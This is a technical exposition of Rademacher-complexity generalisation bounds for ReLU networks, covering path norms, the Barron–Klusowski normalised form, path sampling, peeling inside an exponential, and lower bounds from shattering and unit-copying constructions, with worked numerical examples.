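The L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of the squared path products. It is also invariant under rescaling, and one forward pass with squared weights computes its square. It has a weakness when the network can be arbitrarily wide. If we replace a hidden unit with 100 copies, each with the same incoming weights and a hundredth of the outgoing weights, the function does not change. Each path through the unit becomes 100 paths with a hundredth of the original product, so the L1 path norm does not change either. But the sum of the squared products over these paths falls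 by a factor of 100, because 100 · (1/100)² = 1/100, so the unit's contribution to the L2 path norm shrinks by a factor of ten.

Neyshabur and colleagues used copies of this kind to prove that, in networks with more than two layers, limiting the L2 path norm cannot guarantee generalisation without a limit on the width as well. The same holds for every version that raises the products to a power above one. The L1 version requires no limit on the width.

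Another version measures how far training has moved the weights. For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the sum, over all hidden units, of the absolute outgoing weight times the length of the incoming weight vector. It then replaces the incoming vector with its difference from its random initial value. In the paper's experiments, the new sum was substantially smaller, which makes the bound tighter. However, the sum loses some of its invariance to rescaling, because rescaling the trained weights but not the initial ones changes the difference between them.

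### The normalised form

The rescaled example still has large output weights, 8 and −10. Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, move the whole scale of the network, including the output weights, into a single number, V. They state in Theorem 1 that any ReLU network can be rewritten so that the absolute weights into every unit, including the output, sum to one and all the inputs are multiplied by V.

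They begin by removing negative weights. Every input and every hidden unit gets a twin whose output has the opposite sign, and a negative weight from a unit becomes a positive weight from its twin. This is only bookkeeping, so in the example we can keep the signs and apply the steps to the absolute values.

The first step moves all the weights inwards. By positive homogeneity, a positive number in front of a ReLU can go inside it:

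f(x) = σ(6x₁ − 2x₂) − σ(10x₂)

The numbers multiplying the inputs are now the path products. In a deeper network, a unit may feed several units in the next layer, and each passes a different factor down to it. The formula then needs a separate copy of the unit for every path from that unit to the output.

Next, we add up the absolute path products, which gives V = 18, and divide each of them by V. To leave the function unchanged, we multiply the inputs by V:

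f(x) = σ(1/3 · 18x₁ − 1/9 · 18x₂) − σ(5/9 · 18x₂)

The numbers 1/3, 1/9 and 5/9 are positive and sum to one, so we can read them as the probabilities of drawing each path at random.

The last step hands the weights back to the layers by splitting these probabilities. Imagine drawing a path backwards, starting from the output. It passes through the first hidden unit with probability 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9 and through the second with probability 5/9. These become the absolute output weights. A path through the first unit continues to x₁ with probability (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4 and to x₂ with probability 1/4. A path through the second unit always continues to x₂. With the signs restored, the normalised form is

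f(x) = 4/9 · σ(3/4 · 18x₁ − 1/4 · 18x₂) − 5/9 · σ(18x₂)

At x = (1, 1) it gives 4/9 · 9 − 5/9 · 18 = 4 − 10 = −6, as before.

In a deep network, this step also merges the copies again. The weight of a path is a product, so the backward walk is a Markov chain, meaning that once it reaches a unit, the probabilities for the rest of the path do not depend on how it got there. All copies of a unit therefore receive the same incoming weights, and one unit can replace them.

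Barron and Klusowski warn that the new weights are not in general proportional to the old ones. The old output weights in the example have sizes 2 and 5, but the new ones are in the ratio 4 to 5. The probability that a path passes through a unit depends on the unit's outgoing weight and on everything that flows into the unit from below. Write V_u for the value of unit u in the all-ones pass, which is the path norm of the part of the network that ends at u. The new size of the weight from u to v is then

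|old weight from u to v| · V_u / V_v

For the two output weights, this gives 2 · 4/18 = 4/9 and 5 · 2/18 = 5/9. If a unit has two incoming weights of 1, from units with values 9 and 1 in the all-ones pass, its new weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

The formula is the neuron-wise rescaling rule with c_v = 1/V_v at every hidden unit. The output has no outgoing weight to compensate for the division by V, so the inputs must be multiplied by V. If the network has biases, this includes the constant input, which changes from 1 to V. A single all-ones pass therefore gives V and every factor needed for the normalised form.

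In this form, each unit can only average its inputs, apart from their signs, and a ReLU never increases a number's absolute value. If the original inputs lie between −1 and 1, the inputs to the normalised network lie between −V and V, and so does its output. Doubling the limit on V simply doubles every function in the class, so the Rademacher complexity is exactly proportional to the limit. It is therefore enough to bound the complexity of networks with V = 1, whose layers all have row sums of one. Barron and Klusowski do this with a form of peeling and obtain a bound of order V · √(L + log d)/√n, which does not depend on the width.

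### Sampling paths

Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues (2019) also use the probabilities in the normalised form to derive bounds, but in a different way. In *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling*, they draw M paths at random and build a simpler network from the counts. The new weight of each connection is the fraction of sampled paths reaching its starting unit that continue along it.

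Suppose that three draws from the example yield the path from x₁ through the first unit once and the path from x₂ through the second unit twice. The output weights are then 1/3 and −2/3, each hidden unit keeps a single input, and the sampled network is

18 · (1/3 · σ(x₁) − 2/3 · σ(x₂)) = 6σ(x₁) − 12σ(x₂)

At (1, 1) it outputs −6, the correct value, and at (1, −1) it outputs 6 instead of 8. With more draws, the approximation improves. Theisen and colleagues proved that the typical error on the training inputs is at most

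V · ζ · L / √M

where ζ, the path complexity, measures how evenly the paths spread over the units of each layer. It is 1 if all paths run through the same hidden units, and it can be as large as roughly the average square root of the layer widths.

A sampled network has at most L · M non-zero weights, and the number of different networks that can arise from M draws is finite. One can also count networks that differ only in the order of the units in a layer as one. With this saving, the logarithm of the number is at most M · (log d + 1 + L · log 8), whatever the widths of the hidden layers. Every network with limited V and ζ therefore lies close to a member of a finite list. Standard arguments turn the length of the list into a generalisation bound. For classification with margin threshold γ, its main term is, up to logarithmic factors,

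V · ζ · L · √(L + log d) / (γ√n)

The result covers networks with several classes, as well as convolutional networks.

The researchers also tried the sampling on trained networks with hidden layers of 600, 400 and 200 units. They trained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one on CIFAR-10, and one on CIFAR-10 with random labels. All three reached 100% training accuracy, and their test accuracies were about 98%, 60% and 10%. The MNIST network has about 376 billion paths, but a sampled version built from a million draws classified all the training images correctly. With the same number of draws, the sampled versions of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the one with random labels had training accuracies of 80% and 40%. The networks that generalised better were easier to approximate with few paths.

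For networks of this shape, ζ lies between 1 and 14.9, so the factor ζ · L multiplies the bound by between 4 and 60. Part of this factor comes from approximating the network before counting. Peeling bounds the Rademacher complexity directly and needs no such factor. Theisen and colleagues left open whether a similar technique could remove ζ from their result.

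## The factor of two per layer, and how it is removed

Peeling bounds the complexity of depth-L networks by that of networks with one layer fewer, and repeats the step until only linear predictors remain. For ReLU networks, the standard version of this step doubles the bound. Golowich and colleagues found a way to make the contributions from these doublings add instead of multiply, and Barron and Klusowski combined this method with the normalised form.

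### Peeling one layer

Let F be the class of functions that networks of some fixed depth can compute if the absolute weights into every unit, including the output, sum to at most one. Let F⁺ be the same class with one more layer. All inputs lie between −1 and 1. For a given toss of the signs, write

S(f) = s₁f(x₁) + … + sₙf(xₙ)

The Rademacher complexity of F is then the average of the largest S(f), divided by n.

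A network in F⁺ outputs w₁σ(f₁(x)) + … + w_hσ(f_h(x)), where every f_j belongs to F and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one. Its signed sum is the same combination of the numbers S(σ(f_j)). Such a combination can't exceed the largest absolute value among these numbers, and it reaches that value if all the weight goes to a single unit. So

largest S(f) over F⁺ = largest |S(σ(f))| over F

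For any particular draw of the random signs, a thousand units can fit the signs no better than the best one of them, so the width does not appear in the bound.

Next we remove the absolute value. The largest |S(σ(f))| is either the largest S(σ(f)) or the largest −S(σ(f)). Both are at least zero, because F contains the zero function, so the larger of them is at most their sum. Flipping every sign turns one into the other, and the flipped signs are just as likely, so both have the same average. The average of the largest |S(σ(f))| is therefore at most twice the average of the largest S(σ(f)).

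What remains is to remove the ReLU, which contraction allows. We can do this for one data point at a time. Fix every sign except s₁, and write A(f) for the part of the signed sum that comes from the other points. Averaging over the two values of s₁ gives half of

largest [A(f) + σ(f(x₁))] + largest [A(g) − σ(g(x₁))]

Take the f and g that reach these two maxima. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the sum is at most A(f) + A(g) + |f(x₁) − g(x₁)|. If f(x₁) is the larger of the two outputs, this equals [A(f) + f(x₁)] + [A(g) − g(x₁)]. Otherwise it equals the same expression with f and g swapped. Either way, it is at most what we would get by maximising without the ReLU. Repeating this for the other data points removes the ReLU everywhere, at no cost, and the whole step gives

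Rad(F⁺) ≤ 2 · Rad(F)

Neyshabur and colleagues define Rademacher complexity with an absolute value around the signed sum. The factor of two therefore appears inside the contraction inequality in their proof, but it has the same origin.

A network of depth L has L − 1 layers of ReLUs, so peeling them all costs 2^(L−1). Corollary 2 of Neyshabur and colleagues states the result for a product norm of at most M:

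Rad ≤ 2^(L−1) · M · (complexity of linear predictors of norm 1)

It covers the largest row sum and the Frobenius norm, among others. With Frobenius norms and inputs of length at most B, the right-hand side is 2^(L−1) · MB/√n, which is the linear bound with the extra factor in front. Corollary 7 gives the version for the path norm. It holds for ReLU networks of any shape, layered or not, whose longest path has L weights:

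Rad ≤ 2^(L−1) · V · √(4 log(2d)/n)

Here and below, log is the natural logarithm. The paper's appendix has a 2 instead of the 4 under the root. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) still used this bound for ReLU networks, and notes that some earlier bounds required bounded activations and so did not apply to ReLUs.

### Three data points and an open question

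At depth 20, the factor 2^(L−1) is 524,288. A more careful induction might replace the 2 with a smaller number, but Neyshabur and colleagues showed with a small example that no such induction can bring it down to 1.

They describe each function by its outputs on three data points. Their starting class consists of (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and all mixtures of the two. For six of the eight sign patterns, at least one of the two vectors has a signed sum of 2 or −2. In the other two patterns, the first two signs agree and the third is opposite, so both vectors have a signed sum of zero. The largest absolute signed sums therefore add up to 12 over the eight patterns.

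Now add a layer. A unit with weights 1/2 and −1/2 on the two original functions receives (1/2, −1/2, 0), and its ReLU turns this into (1/2, 0, 0). The signed sum of this vector is 1/2 or −1/2 for every pattern. That doesn't help in the six patterns that already reach 2, but it adds 1/2 in each of the two that had zero, so the total rises from 12 to 13. Dividing by the eight patterns and the three points gives complexities of 12/24 and 13/24. (The paper prints sixteenths instead, with the same ratio.)

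So if an inequality bounds the complexity after a layer by a constant times the complexity before it, and holds for every starting class, the constant must be at least 13/12. Even with a constant of 13/12, applying the inequality 99 times, for a network of depth 100, would multiply the bound by about 2,800. A proof that tracks only the Rademacher complexity from one layer to the next therefore cannot avoid this growth in the bound. The example does not show that the complexity of real networks grows in this way, because the two starting vectors are chosen by hand.

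The factor of two does not arise for activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh. For these, −S(σ(f)) equals S(σ(−f)), and F contains −f whenever it contains f, so the absolute value can be dropped without adding a factor of two. Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound without the exponential factor for such activations. But tanh is not positively homogeneous, so the path norm no longer matches the smallest product norm. No useful activation has both properties, because a positively homogeneous activation with this antisymmetry has the same slope on both sides of zero, which makes the network linear.

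So they left open whether limiting V or a product norm gives ReLU networks a guarantee that does not depend on depth at all, or whether deeper networks need more data even then.

### Peeling inside an exponential

Two years later, Golowich and colleagues kept the doubling but applied it to a different quantity. Squares are enough to show why this helps. Suppose we follow the average of the *square* of the largest signed sum from layer to layer. The square of the larger of two non-negative numbers is at most the sum of their squares, so the bound on this average also doubles with each layer. Taking the square root after L − 1 layers gives a factor of 2^((L−1)/2), which at depth 20 is 724 instead of 524,288. Using the p-th power would reduce the factor to 2^((L−1)/p), but a high power gives more weight to unusually large sums, which increases the part of the bound that comes from the data.

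Golowich and colleagues use the exponential, which grows faster than any power. Because its graph curves upwards, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). For any t > 0, this gives

n · Rad ≤ (1/t) · log(average of exp(t · largest S(f)))

Their Theorem 1 covers networks whose weight matrices W₁, …, W_L have Frobenius norms of at most N₁, …, N_L, with product M. The proof removes the layers in order, starting from the output.

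The output layer is a single row of length at most N_L. By choosing its direction, one can make the signed sum as large as N_L times the length of the vector

s₁σ(W_{L−1}g(x₁)) + … + sₙσ(W_{L−1}g(xₙ))

where g stands for everything below layer L − 1. Each row w of W_{L−1} contributes one coordinate to this vector. By positive homogeneity, we can take the length of w out of the ReLU, which leaves a row u of length one inside. The squared length of the vector is then a sum over the rows, in which the squared length of each row multiplies the square of s₁σ(u·g(x₁)) + … + sₙσ(u·g(xₙ)). The squared row lengths add up to at most N_{L−1}², so the sum is largest if one row has the whole norm. Again only the best unit counts.

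An absolute value remains around the signed sum of that unit. We remove it with

exp(|z|) ≤ exp(z) + exp(−z)

which costs a factor of two, as before, but now the two stands in front of the exponential and not in the exponent. Contraction then removes the ReLU. The signed sum of u·g is at most the length of the vector s₁g(x₁) + … + sₙg(xₙ), so we are back where we started, with one layer fewer and N_{L−1} as a factor in the exponent.

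Contraction inside an exponential needs one more check. Let P and Q be the largest values of A(f) + f(x₁) and A(f) − f(x₁), and let X and Y be the same two maxima with σ(f(x₁)) in place of f(x₁). We already showed that X + Y ≤ P + Q. We also need that neither X nor Y exceeds the larger of P and Q, which holds because the absolute value of σ(z) is at most that of z. If two numbers have no larger sum and no larger maximum than P and Q, the sum of their exponentials is at most e^P + e^Q. Replacing X and Y by P and Q therefore cannot decrease the average of the exponentials, so we can remove the ReLU without introducing an extra factor.

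When all the layers are gone, the average of the exponentials is at most

2^L · average of exp(tZ), where Z = M · (length of s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ)

Taking the logarithm turns 2^L into L log 2, which is the decisive step. Dividing by t gives L log 2/t. For inputs of length at most B, the average of Z is at most MB√n, by the calculation for linear predictors. Z also varies around its average. Flipping one sign changes it by at most 2MB, and a standard concentration inequality shows that this variation adds at most tM²B²n/2. Altogether,

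n · Rad ≤ L log 2/t + MB√n + tM²B²n/2

A large t makes the layers cheap and the variation expensive. The best choice is t = √(2L log 2)/(MB√n), and dividing by n gives Theorem 1:

Rad ≤ (√(2 log 2 · L) + 1) · MB/√n

At depth 20, the new bound multiplies MB/√n by 6.3, while plain peeling multiplies it by 524,288. Plain peeling is slightly better at depths one and two, where its factors are 1 and 2, compared with 2.2 and 2.7 for the new bound. The new bound is lower from depth three on.

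Golowich and colleagues also considered functions that grow faster than the exponential, since their inverses would shrink 2^L even further. But the average of such a function over the coin tosses is difficult to control.

### The same argument on the normalised form

Barron and Klusowski apply the exponential argument to networks in normalised form, in which the absolute weights into every unit sum to one and the inputs carry the factor V. For all ReLU networks of depth L with path norm at most V, and inputs between −1 and 1, they obtain

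Rad ≤ V · √(2(L log 2 + log(2d))/n)

The proof needs little that is new. After the normalisation, every network in question belongs to the class from the beginning of this section, with inputs between −V and V. (If its path norm is smaller than V, we shrink its output weights accordingly, and they then sum to less than one.) Write T(F) for the average of exp(t · largest S(f)) over this class at some depth. As in plain peeling, the best choice puts all the weight on a single unit. Removing the absolute value doubles the average, and contraction removes the ReLU, so

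T(F⁺) ≤ 2 · T(F)

This inequality contains no weight norm because all the row sums are one. After L − 1 steps, only the linear predictors are left.

The signed sum of a linear predictor whose absolute weights sum to at most one is again largest if a single input has all the weight. It is therefore at most the largest of 2d numbers, two for each input j:

+V · (s₁x₁ⱼ + … + sₙxₙⱼ) and −V · (s₁x₁ⱼ + … + sₙxₙⱼ)

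where xᵢⱼ is the j-th coordinate of data point i. The exponential of the largest number is at most the sum of all 2d exponentials, so we can average each of them separately. The coin tosses are independent, which turns the average of each exponential into a product of n factors of the form

(exp(tVx) + exp(−tVx))/2 ≤ exp(t²V²x²/2)

This inequality follows from comparing the two power series term by term. Since x² is at most 1, the product is at most exp(t²V²n/2), and the sum over all 2d candidates is at most 2d · exp(t²V²n/2).

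Multiplying by 2^(L−1), which we round up to 2^L, taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives

n · Rad ≤ (L log 2 + log(2d))/t + tV²n/2

The sum of the two terms is smallest at t = √(2(L log 2 + log(2d))/n)/V, where they are equal. The sum is then V · √(2n(L log 2 + log(2d))), and dividing by n completes the proof. Each layer doubles the number of exponentials in the sum and the inputs multiply it by 2d, but this number enters the bound only through its logarithm.

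The choice of t matters a good deal. For V = 1, L = 20, d = 784 and n = 10,000, the terms are:

| t | Layers and inputs | Data | Bound on Rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,122 | 50 | 0.217 |
| 0.065 | 326 | 325 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 2,500 | 0.254 |

Barron and Klusowski also prove the bound for Gaussian complexity, which replaces the coin tosses by draws from a normal distribution.

### What each device contributes

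Rescaling alone does not remove the exponential factor. For Corollary 7, Neyshabur and colleagues rescale each network so that its product norm equals its path norm, and then peel in the ordinary way. The resulting bound contains both V and 2^(L−1).

The exponential argument alone leaves a product norm in the bound. Theorem 2 of Golowich and colleagues is the closest counterpart, because it uses the largest row sums. With M for their product, and inputs between −1 and 1, it states that

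Rad ≤ 2M · √(L + 1 + log d)/√n

The theorem doesn't require positive homogeneity, so it also holds for activations without rescaling symmetry, such as tanh. But rescaling a ReLU network can inflate M. In the earlier example σ(x₁) + σ(x₂), rescaling one hidden unit by a factor of 10 makes the bound 5.5 times as large, although V is still 2.

Peeling directly under a limit on V would not work either. Each peeling step takes out the norm of one layer, but as Gonon and colleagues point out, a limit on V does not limit the norm of any single layer, because the weights can be rescaled. The weights therefore have to be normalised first. Barron and Klusowski credit Golowich and colleagues with the peeling and describe their own main improvement as using V in place of the product norm.

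The table gives the number that multiplies V/√n (M/√n for the bound of Golowich and colleagues) at d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

| Depth L | Neyshabur and colleagues (times V) | Golowich and colleagues, row sums (times M) | Barron and Klusowski (times V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 87 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,778 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 million | 10.5 | 6.5 |
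| 100 | 3.4 · 10³⁰ | 20.8 | 12.4 |

With the smaller constant from the appendix of Neyshabur and colleagues, the entry at depth 20 would be 2.0 million. The older bound would need about 190 billion times as many examples to match the newest one. MNIST has 60,000 training images. At depth 20, Barron and Klusowski's bound on the Rademacher complexity falls below 1 if V is less than about 38, whereas the older bound requires V to be less than 0.00009.

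L is the number of weight layers in all three papers, so the columns are comparable. The papers differ in how many factors of two they include. Neyshabur and colleagues include one for each layer of ReLUs, L − 1 in total, and the other two papers include one for each weight layer. With L − 1, the 6.5 would become 6.4. Barron and Klusowski also count the constant input for the biases as one of the d inputs, which makes d 785 for MNIST and leaves the rounded values unchanged. Their printed formula is n times the one above, because they do not divide the signed sum by n.

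### Using the bound on a trained network

The theorems assume a limit on V that was fixed before anyone saw the data, but training usually imposes no such limit. The standard remedy, which Golowich and colleagues describe, is to apply the theorem to each of the limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, dividing the permitted probability of failure among them. A trained network with V = 50 is then covered by the limit of 64. The smallest limit that covers a network is less than twice its V, provided that V is at least 1. Dividing the probability adds only a small term to the bound.

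A bound with a mild factor for depth still grows exponentially if the norm does. Golowich and colleagues call their assumption of a bounded product norm "quite restrictive in practice", since a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer makes the product 2^L. V is also 2^L if the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to 2, and no rescaling can reduce it.

The choice of matrix norm can also matter more than the factor for depth. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had already avoided the exponential factor in 2017, by approximating each layer with a member of a finite list instead of peeling. Their bound contains the product of spectral norms and, as Golowich and colleagues note, a further factor of at least L^(3/2), which is 89 at depth 20. This is larger than 6.3, but the 6.3 multiplies a product of Frobenius norms. According to the *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, a Frobenius norm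 can exceed the spectral norm by a factor of the square root of the width. Over nineteen layers of 1,000 units, the two products can therefore differ by a factor of more than 10²⁸. The extra factor in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is at most L^(3/2) times the width, or about 89,000 here, apart from logarithms. Their bound is therefore far smaller for wide networks whose layers stretch many directions about equally.

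The lecture notes add that it is unclear how to prove that bound by peeling. They also criticise both methods for treating the layers one at a time, without accounting for how the layers work together. Each peeling step allows for the worst unit that the layers below could produce, whether or not one trained network could contain all these worst cases.

Peeling inside an exponential is still a standard tool. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* for networks with more weights than training examples, and the resulting bounds allow layers of any width. Nakhleh and Nowak's bound for their wider family of activations also depends only mildly on depth. Ignoring logarithms, its explicit depth factor is in almost all cases at most √L or L, depending on the size of one constant in their set-up.

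## How much dependence on depth has to remain

A bound depends on depth explicitly if its formula contains L, as in the factor √L that remains after peeling inside an exponential. It can also depend on depth implicitly, through a quantity that tends to grow with depth, such as a product norm or V. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 1.5, increasing the depth from 10 to 20 multiplies √L by 1.4 and the product norm by 58.

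### From a deep network to a function of one variable

Networks with one unit per layer, which Golowich and colleagues call "ultra-thin", have complexity of order MB/√n at every depth, so the factor √L is not always necessary. Golowich and colleagues' general bound for Frobenius norms still multiplies MB/√n by 12.8 at depth 100.

Wider networks can come close to this case. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest of them, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A matrix with only one non-zero singular value has rank one and turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector, so its output can vary only by a single number.

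Suppose a network has no ReLUs and its hidden matrices are diagonal, each with a Frobenius norm of 1. The network then multiplies each coordinate by the product of its diagonal entries across the layers. If every matrix has 1/√2 in the same two diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere, twenty layers shrink those two coordinates by a factor of about 1,000. To avoid this, nearly all of the Frobenius norm in nearly every layer must come from the same diagonal entry, which makes the matrices almost rank one.

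Golowich and colleagues proved a general version of this. In every layer, the Frobenius norm divided by the spectral norm is at least 1. If the product of these ratios over all layers is Q, at least one of the first r layers must have a ratio of at most Q^(1/r), which is 1.0046 for Q = 100 and r = 1,000. Keeping only the largest singular value of that layer changes its matrix by at most √(1.0046² − 1), or about 10%, of its spectral norm. The network's output then changes by at most 10% of B times the product of the spectral norms.

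After the replacement, the network's output depends on its input only through one number. A network of depth at most r computes that number, and the remaining layers, however many there are, compute a function of it. Functions of one variable form a small class if their slope is limited. On a grid of spacing ε between −R and R, an approximating function only has to go up, down or stay level at each step, which leaves about 3^(2R/ε) possibilities. Golowich and colleagues showed that adding an arbitrary function with limited slope to the end of a network increases the Rademacher complexity by little more than a logarithmic factor.

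It remains to choose r. Apart from constants and logarithms, peeling r layers contributes √(r/n), and the approximation contributes √(1/r). The two are equal at r = √n, which gives

Rad ≲ MB · min(n^(−1/4), √(L/n))

where M is the product of the Frobenius norms. The omitted logarithms include one of Q, so Q must not be too large.

For n = 1,000,000, the depth-free term is 0.032. The depth-dependent term is 0.0045 at depth 20 and reaches 0.032 only at depth 1,000, so the conversion helps only in networks deeper than that. Including the logarithms raises this threshold to above 51,000 layers. The depth-free bound also shrinks more slowly as n grows, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of four times.

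The conversion also works for other bounds. For example, it replaces L^(3/2)/√n with n^(−1/8) in the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, again ignoring logarithms and norms. With a million examples, the depth-free term is smaller than the original beyond about 32 layers, but its value is 0.18.

### Peeling in blocks

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, often removes the explicit factor without giving up the rate 1/√n. Suppose that every layer has a limit on its spectral norm and one on its Frobenius norm. Let R(k) be the product of the first k spectral limits divided by the product of the first k Frobenius limits, with R(0) = 1. Then

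Rad ≤ 15 · MB/√n · √(R(0) + R(1) + … + R(L−1))

If the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm is 1/2 in every layer, as for a matrix with four equal singular values, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which stays below 2 at any depth. If every matrix has rank one, the ratio is 1 in every layer, all L terms equal 1, and the bound keeps its factor of √L. The theorem therefore does not remove √L for ultra-thin networks.

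A layer's ratio enters every later term, so a small ratio reduces the sum more in an early layer than in a late one. At depth 100, with ratios of 1 everywhere else, a ratio of 1/10 reduces the sum from 100 to 10.9 if it is in the first layer, but only to 55 if it is in layer 50.

Sellke's proof changes one step of the exponential argument. Golowich and colleagues peel off all the layers first, so flipping one random sign can change the remaining quantity by 2MB, where M includes the Frobenius norms of all the layers. Sellke stops at intermediate layers. The output of the first k layers is at most B times the product of their *spectral* norms, so flipping a sign there has a smaller effect. This allows a larger t in the exponential, which reduces how much the layers of the next block add to the bound. A block from layer j to layer k adds 5 · R(j) · √(k − j) to the factor in front of MB/√n.

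When each ratio is 1/2 and each block has one layer, these contributions add up to less than 10. This sum is smaller than Golowich and colleagues' factor for networks of depth 59 or more.

Neuron-wise rescaling can change the ratios, although layer-wise rescaling cannot. In the earlier example σ(x₁) + σ(x₂), the first matrix has a ratio of 0.71. Rescaling one unit by a factor of 10 raises it to 0.995, because one large row dominates the matrix. An unfavourable rescaling can therefore bring back the explicit factor as well as increase M.

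### The cost inside the norms

Sellke's sum is small when the Frobenius norms are much larger than the spectral norms, but M is then large. If every layer has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 2, each layer doubles M, so the bound still grows exponentially with depth even though it no longer contains √L.

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, calculate this implicit dependence on depth for layers with spectral norm 1 and r equal singular values. Each layer has a Frobenius norm of √r, so the number of examples needed for the bound grows like r^L. With ten singular values, each layer's norm is 3.16, and the product over ten layers is 100,000. Although none of these layers can make a vector longer, the bound of Golowich and colleagues on the Rademacher complexity for inputs of length 1 falls below 1 only with more than 220 billion examples.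 The explicit dependence on depth contributes a factor of 4.7 to that bound.

The path norm avoids this growth in some networks but not in others. The 4×4 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 2, but each row sums to 1, so adding it as a layer leaves V unchanged. A 4×4 matrix with entries ±1/2 and perpendicular rows has the same two norms, but the absolute values in each row sum to 2. Each such layer therefore doubles the values in the all-ones pass, and twenty of them multiply V by about a million.

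Ledent and colleagues reduce the implicit dependence on depth by combining norms with a count of the parameters that a low-rank matrix needs. At one end of their family of bounds, the required number of examples is of order width · r · L², up to logarithms. For width 1,000, rank 10 and depth 10, that is a million, compared with r^L = 10 billion. But the bound then depends explicitly on both depth and width.

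### Additive norms: the exponential stays

Lower bounds show how much better proofs could improve such results. A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The labels of half the points then don't rule out any labelling of the other half. If networks within a norm limit can shatter n points, no proof can guarantee generalisation for all data distributions from fewer than n examples, up to a constant factor.

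Neyshabur and colleagues shatter all n = 2^d inputs whose coordinates are ±1. The version below adds biases to their construction and uses the labels 0 and 1. Each point gets its own hidden unit, whose weights are the point's coordinates and whose bias is −(d − 1). The unit outputs 1 at its own point and 0 at the others, so an output weight of 1 or 0 gives the point its label. Extra layers, each with one unit and a weight of 1, pass the result on unchanged.

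The first matrix, biases included, has a Frobenius norm of at most d√n, and the second at most √n, so the product norm is at most d · n at any depth. But layer-wise rescaling can spread this product evenly over the layers, so a deep network needs only a small norm in each. If every layer may have a Frobenius norm of 2, the product at depth 10 is 1,024, which is enough to shatter 128 points. At depth 20 it is 1,048,576, enough for 65,536 points. The sum of squared weights in the deeper network is 80, whereas a network of depth 2 with the same product needs a sum of about 2.1 million.

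A limit on an additive norm therefore cannot prevent exponential growth with depth if the allowance per layer stays the same. Neyshabur and colleagues prove this for both the sum of absolute weights and weight decay. If the total stays the same instead, the largest possible product norm eventually falls with depth, because each layer receives a smaller share. For a sum of squares of 80 and depth L, it is (80/L)^(L/2), which peaks at about 2.5 million near depth 29 and returns to 1 at depth 80.

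This also reconciles two descriptions of networks trained with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, known as L1 regularisation. *Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) gives an error guarantee that requires a penalty proportional to

(2/L)^L · √(L · log(2P)) · log(2n)/√n

for ReLUs, where P is the number of parameters and L, here only, counts the hidden layers. The paper describes this as an almost exponential decrease with depth if everything else is fixed. The number of parameters hardly matters: a network with ten hidden layers of 50 units and 100 inputs has 27,550 parameters, for which √log(2P) is 3.3.

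By contrast, Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, describe bounds of this type as growing exponentially with depth. They write them as √(L/n) · (2A/L)^L, where A is the sum of all absolute weights. If A grows in proportion to the number of layers, say A = 2L, the expression contains the factor 4^L and grows exponentially. If A is fixed at 1, it shrinks rapidly with depth, because holding the total weight fixed forces the functions to become small.

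### Averaging copies: which norms leave the width out

Copying units, which shrinks the L2 path norm, also shows which other norms need a separate limit on the width. In the shattering network, Neyshabur and colleagues replace the top unit by H identical copies and add a new unit that averages them, with a weight of 1/H on each. The output stays the same. For H = 100, the effect on a product norm depends on the matrix norm:

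| Norm | Factor from the 100 copies | Norm of the averaging unit | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest row sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest row length | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spectral norm | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

If we measure each layer by its largest row length, each extra layer makes the product ten times smaller. A network of depth 10 can have eight such layers, which reduce the product by a factor of 100 million. With more copies the product becomes as small as we like, so networks can shatter any number of points even under a tiny limit on the product.

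More generally, if the weights entering each unit have a limited Lp norm, the averaging unit has norm H^(1/p − 1). This equals 1 only for p = 1, so limiting any other per-unit Lp norm leaves a dependence on width in networks with more than two layers. Two-layer networks cannot include the averaging step, and a limit on row lengths is sufficient for them. Penalties on all the weights together, by contrast, also count the weights of the copies. Weight decay, with p = 2, is just strong enough to remove any advantage from copying, but any power above 2 fails to do so from depth 3 on.

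### Spectral norms alone

The copying argument does not affect the spectral norm, but Golowich and colleagues use another construction for that norm. Every input is B times one of h coordinate vectors, and each coordinate has n/h examples. The first matrix is diagonal, and a spectral norm of 1 allows each diagonal entry to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the others are. The next step outputs the largest coordinate. The network can therefore output either B or 0 on each group of examples that share a coordinate, independently of the other groups.

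To match random signs, the network should output B on each group whose signs have a positive sum. With n = 10,000 and h = 100, a group contributes about 4B on average, so the Rademacher complexity is about 100 · 4B/10,000 = 0.04B. In general it is of order B√(h/n), which grows with the width h. A Frobenius norm of 1 would allow only 0.1 for each of the 100 entries, which would remove the extra factor √h.

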